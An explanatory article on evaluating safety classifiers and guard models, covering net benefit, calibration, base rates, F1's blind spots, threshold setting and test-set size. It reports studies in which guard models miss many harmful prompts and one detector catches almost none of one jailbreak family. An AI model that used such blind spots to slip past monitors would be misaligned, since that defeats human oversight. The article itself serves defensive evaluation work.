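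A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, each corresponding to a cost ratio, so it is useful when people disagree about the ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) cites the 2006 article in *Medical Decision Making* that presented decision curve analysis as a new method.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, and 10% is a common recommendation. At 10%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 9, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones. The net benefit is

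(414 − 164 ÷ 9) ÷ 894 = 0.44

Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX's small numerical advantage over that policy is equivalent to sparing 13 of every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one at every threshold in the clinicians' range.

Net benefit uses the threshold set by the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, here 10%. Expected cost, as Van Calster and colleagues define it, uses whichever threshold does the least harm on the test data. For ADNEX this was 6%, because the model underestimated the risk in these patients, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. An operator who will keep the 10% threshold should look at net benefit, because expected cost assumes that someone will adjust the threshold to compensate for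 the underestimated risk.

When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to correct its probabilities, its sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose, but its accuracy and F1 fell considerably because it also flagged more benign tumours. A team judging the correction by either score would have rejected it, although all the measures that reward correct probabilities improved.

### Calibration error

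Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. Cases are grouped by predicted probability, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean prediction and its observed frequency, weighted by group size. It does not account for the relative harm of missed dangers and false alarms, or show whether the classifier overestimates or underestimates danger.

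Calibration error can also be low when the probabilities are wrong where the decision depends on them. In the earlier example, a system with a 1% threshold passed a group of cases with a predicted risk of 0.5% and a true risk of 3%. If that group made up a tenth of all cases, it would add only 0.25 percentage points to the calibration error.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared calibration with misses and false alarms. Hu asked language models to flag or pass about 200 items from each of seven public safety test sets. Roughly half the items were harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error (12.7%) but missed 54% of harmful items. Its calibration error was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones, so reporting the two separately would have given some warning of the misses.

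Hu also adjusted each model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no labels, because the threshold was 50% and the method never moves a probability across that point. Better calibration makes it possible to choose a good threshold, but the number of misses stays the same until someone changes the threshold.

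### The same filters at two base rates

Hu tested four dedicated moderation filters on six of the seven test sets. The table gives their average error rates and the accuracies calculated from those rates for traffic in which 1% or 50% of items are harmful.

| Filter | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy at 1% | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 95.7% | 73.0% |
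| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |

ShieldGemma is the most accurate of the four when 1% of items are harmful and the least accurate when half are. It is more accurate than WildGuard whenever fewer than about 19% of items are harmful, even though it misses almost five times as many harmful items. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic does, so a filter can have poor accuracy in a published test and excellent accuracy in deployment without catching a larger share of the harmful items.

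At a base rate of 1%, ShieldGemma avoids about 23 false alarms for each extra miss. It is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. WildGuard has lower rates of both errors than Aegis, so on these figures it is better at any base rate, however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

These comparisons apply to the filters as Hu ran them, and a lower threshold could reduce ShieldGemma's misses. ShieldGemma's policy also covers only four types of harm, so some of the content it missed was content it was not designed to catch. WildGuard had an advantage on one test set because the set overlapped with its training data.

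### What developers of guard models report

Many papers on moderation filters, or guard models, report F1 as the main result. Two guards with the same F1 can have very different miss rates. With 100 dangerous and 100 safe prompts, a guard with 22 false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 0.90, and so does a guard with 18 misses and no false alarms.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for finance, medicine and law. On the paper's own test prompts, the guard has an F1 score of 93.3%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard. The main tables report only F1, so readers cannot tell from them whether ExpGuard's advantage comes from fewer misses or fewer false alarms. *TRACE* (2026), a test of guards for models that write out their reasoning, defines both error rates alongside F1. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall on each family of attacks with the false alarm rate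 held to a strict limit, such as 1%.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guards by recall, false-alarm rate and F1. It left out AUPRC because many commercial guards give only a label, and it is unclear whether the probabilities from other guards are calibrated. F1 alone would have hidden a large difference in how many unsafe messages two of the guards missed. On messages from social media, a guard based on GPT-4o had the highest F1, 76.8%, just above WildGuard's 76.0%, but it missed 21.9% of unsafe messages, while WildGuard missed 14.9%. Kang and colleagues found that guards often lean towards misses, which they call a "conservative bias", although a conservative safety classifier would lean towards false alarms.

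Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue for weighted F1 in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. This measure calculates F1 separately for the dangerous and safe classes, then averages the two scores, weighted by the number of cases in each class. The researchers, who work for a company that sells guards, reason that most real requests are harmless and that blocking too many of them makes a system much less useful.

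This is a good reason to measure false alarms, but weighted F1 gives misses very little influence when danger is rare. In the 100,000-case example, the old classifier scores 0.939 and the new one 0.983, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 0.985. Kumar and colleagues partly avoid the problem by reporting results for attacks and harmless prompts separately. Microsoft's Azure filter, for instance, scored 1.000 on one set of harmless prompts and 0.010 on one set of attacks.

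*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting precision and recall separately, because a false block creates some work for a reviewer while a miss lets a real violation through. Unlike precision, the false-alarm rate does not change with the base rate of violations, so an operator can combine it with the miss rate to calculate expected harm for any traffic.

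### Setting the threshold on separate data

A test gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate only if the developer set the threshold without using the test cases. If the developer sets it just below the lowest-scoring dangerous case in the test set, the classifier will have no misses in the test, even if it assigns scores at random. If the test set contains 20 dangerous cases, the next dangerous case from the same population has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lower than all of them, so the expected miss rate on new cases is about 4.8%.

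A developer needs one set of cases for training, another for choosing the threshold and a third for testing. Measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate also requires these separate sets. With 100 safe test cases, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms depends on the score of a single case.

The cases used to set the threshold should also resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With one of these models, its average recall was 96.5%, but at that threshold it flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts, a rate few operators would accept. Resetting the threshold on real prompts reduced false alarms to 5.4% but also reduced recall to 57.0%.

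Choosing the best of many versions by test score also inflates that score. The detector's published settings included a random seed for each of the four chat models. When Tehabsim and colleagues tried about 50 seeds per model, the published seed had the highest average AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth. They do not speculate about the reason, but recommend reporting results across several seeds.

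### How many dangerous test cases are enough

A test with no misses does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If the test cases are independent,

chance of no misses in n dangerous cases = (1 − miss rate)ⁿ

A classifier with a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of missing none of 300 dangerous cases. If a classifier misses none of 300, its miss rate is therefore below about 1% at 95% confidence. When a test finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of dangerous cases. Adding safe cases to the test does not lower this limit.

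| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases needed, no misses | Dangerous cases needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Gharib and colleagues used automotive safety standards to derive an acceptable risk of 0.01, or one missed attack in 100, for the classifier that monitors a car's network for intruders. Testing that limit is feasible, but testing much stricter limits is often impractical. If a filter receives 100 requests a year that could each lead to a catastrophe, a 1% miss rate means one miss a year on average. Showing that misses happen less than once a decade would take about 3,000 realistic test cases of that kind. An operator who can't collect that many needs other safeguards to limit the damage from a miss.

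Comparing two versions on the same cases makes better use of a small test set. The informative cases are those that one version catches and the other misses. If two equally good versions disagree on five dangerous cases, the chance that the new version misses all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%. An increase of one percentage point in the miss rate would produce five such misses in a test of about 500 dangerous cases.

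These calculations fail if the test cases are too alike. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks, just as the 16 versions of each ChatGPT Health vignette were not 16 independent tests. Deliberately difficult cases can show how a guard fails, but not how often it would fail on real traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis* gives this warning about its own failure rates, which come from 29 cases, many of them written to evade the guard's known rules.

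### What an average miss rate hides

Five of the six general-purpose models in Hu's study missed none of the 100 dangerous prompts in the XSTest test set. By the calculation above, this suggests a miss rate below about 3% for prompts of that kind. The same five missed 13% to 38% of the harmful items in the BeaverTails test set.

A detector may catch some families of jailbreaks much less often than others, and attackers can use the ones it misses. With one chat model, the detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' study caught an average of 74.2% of jailbreaks across 12 families but only 0.2% of those in one family. The average would be a poor guide to safety once attackers discovered that family.

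Fixing a detector's weakest point can also make it worse elsewhere. The detector compares each prompt with a stored set of reference examples. Replacing some of these with examples resembling the missed family raised recall on that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average recall on the other 11 from 78.5% to 72.7%. With a different chat model, the same kind of change lowered recall on the target family from 43.8% to 32.4%, and on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

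An average miss rate also hides how severe the misses are. Suppose a test contains 990 mild cases that each do 1 unit of harm if missed, and 10 severe cases that each do 1,000 units. Classifier A misses 50 mild cases and no severe ones. Classifier B misses 10 mild cases and 5 severe ones. B has the lower miss rate, 1.5% instead of 5%, but its misses do 5,010 units of harm, compared with 50 for A.

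Weighting each miss by its harm would reveal the difference, but ten severe cases are too few to establish that A is safe. Even with no misses in ten cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 26%. Severe dangers therefore need their own test set, large enough to put an upper limit on their miss rate.

### Figures to report when replacing a classifier

For medical prediction models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition. Someone replacing a safety classifier also needs to know what will change at the thresholds in use. The following figures would make a loss of safety hard to overlook:

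1. The misses and false alarms of both versions on the same test cases, with the numbers of dangerous and safe cases and the source of the data used to set each threshold.
2. The number of dangerous cases that only the new version missed, and the number that only the old version missed.
3. The miss rate for each type and severity of danger, with its upper 95% confidence limit.
4. The false-alarm rate of both versions on recent real traffic.
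5. The estimated base rate, and the number of false alarms avoided for each extra miss at that rate.
6. The expected harm from each version across the range of cost ratios that the people affected consider reasonable.
7. The miss rate of the whole system, after human reviewers and other safeguards have had a chance to catch the classifier's misses.
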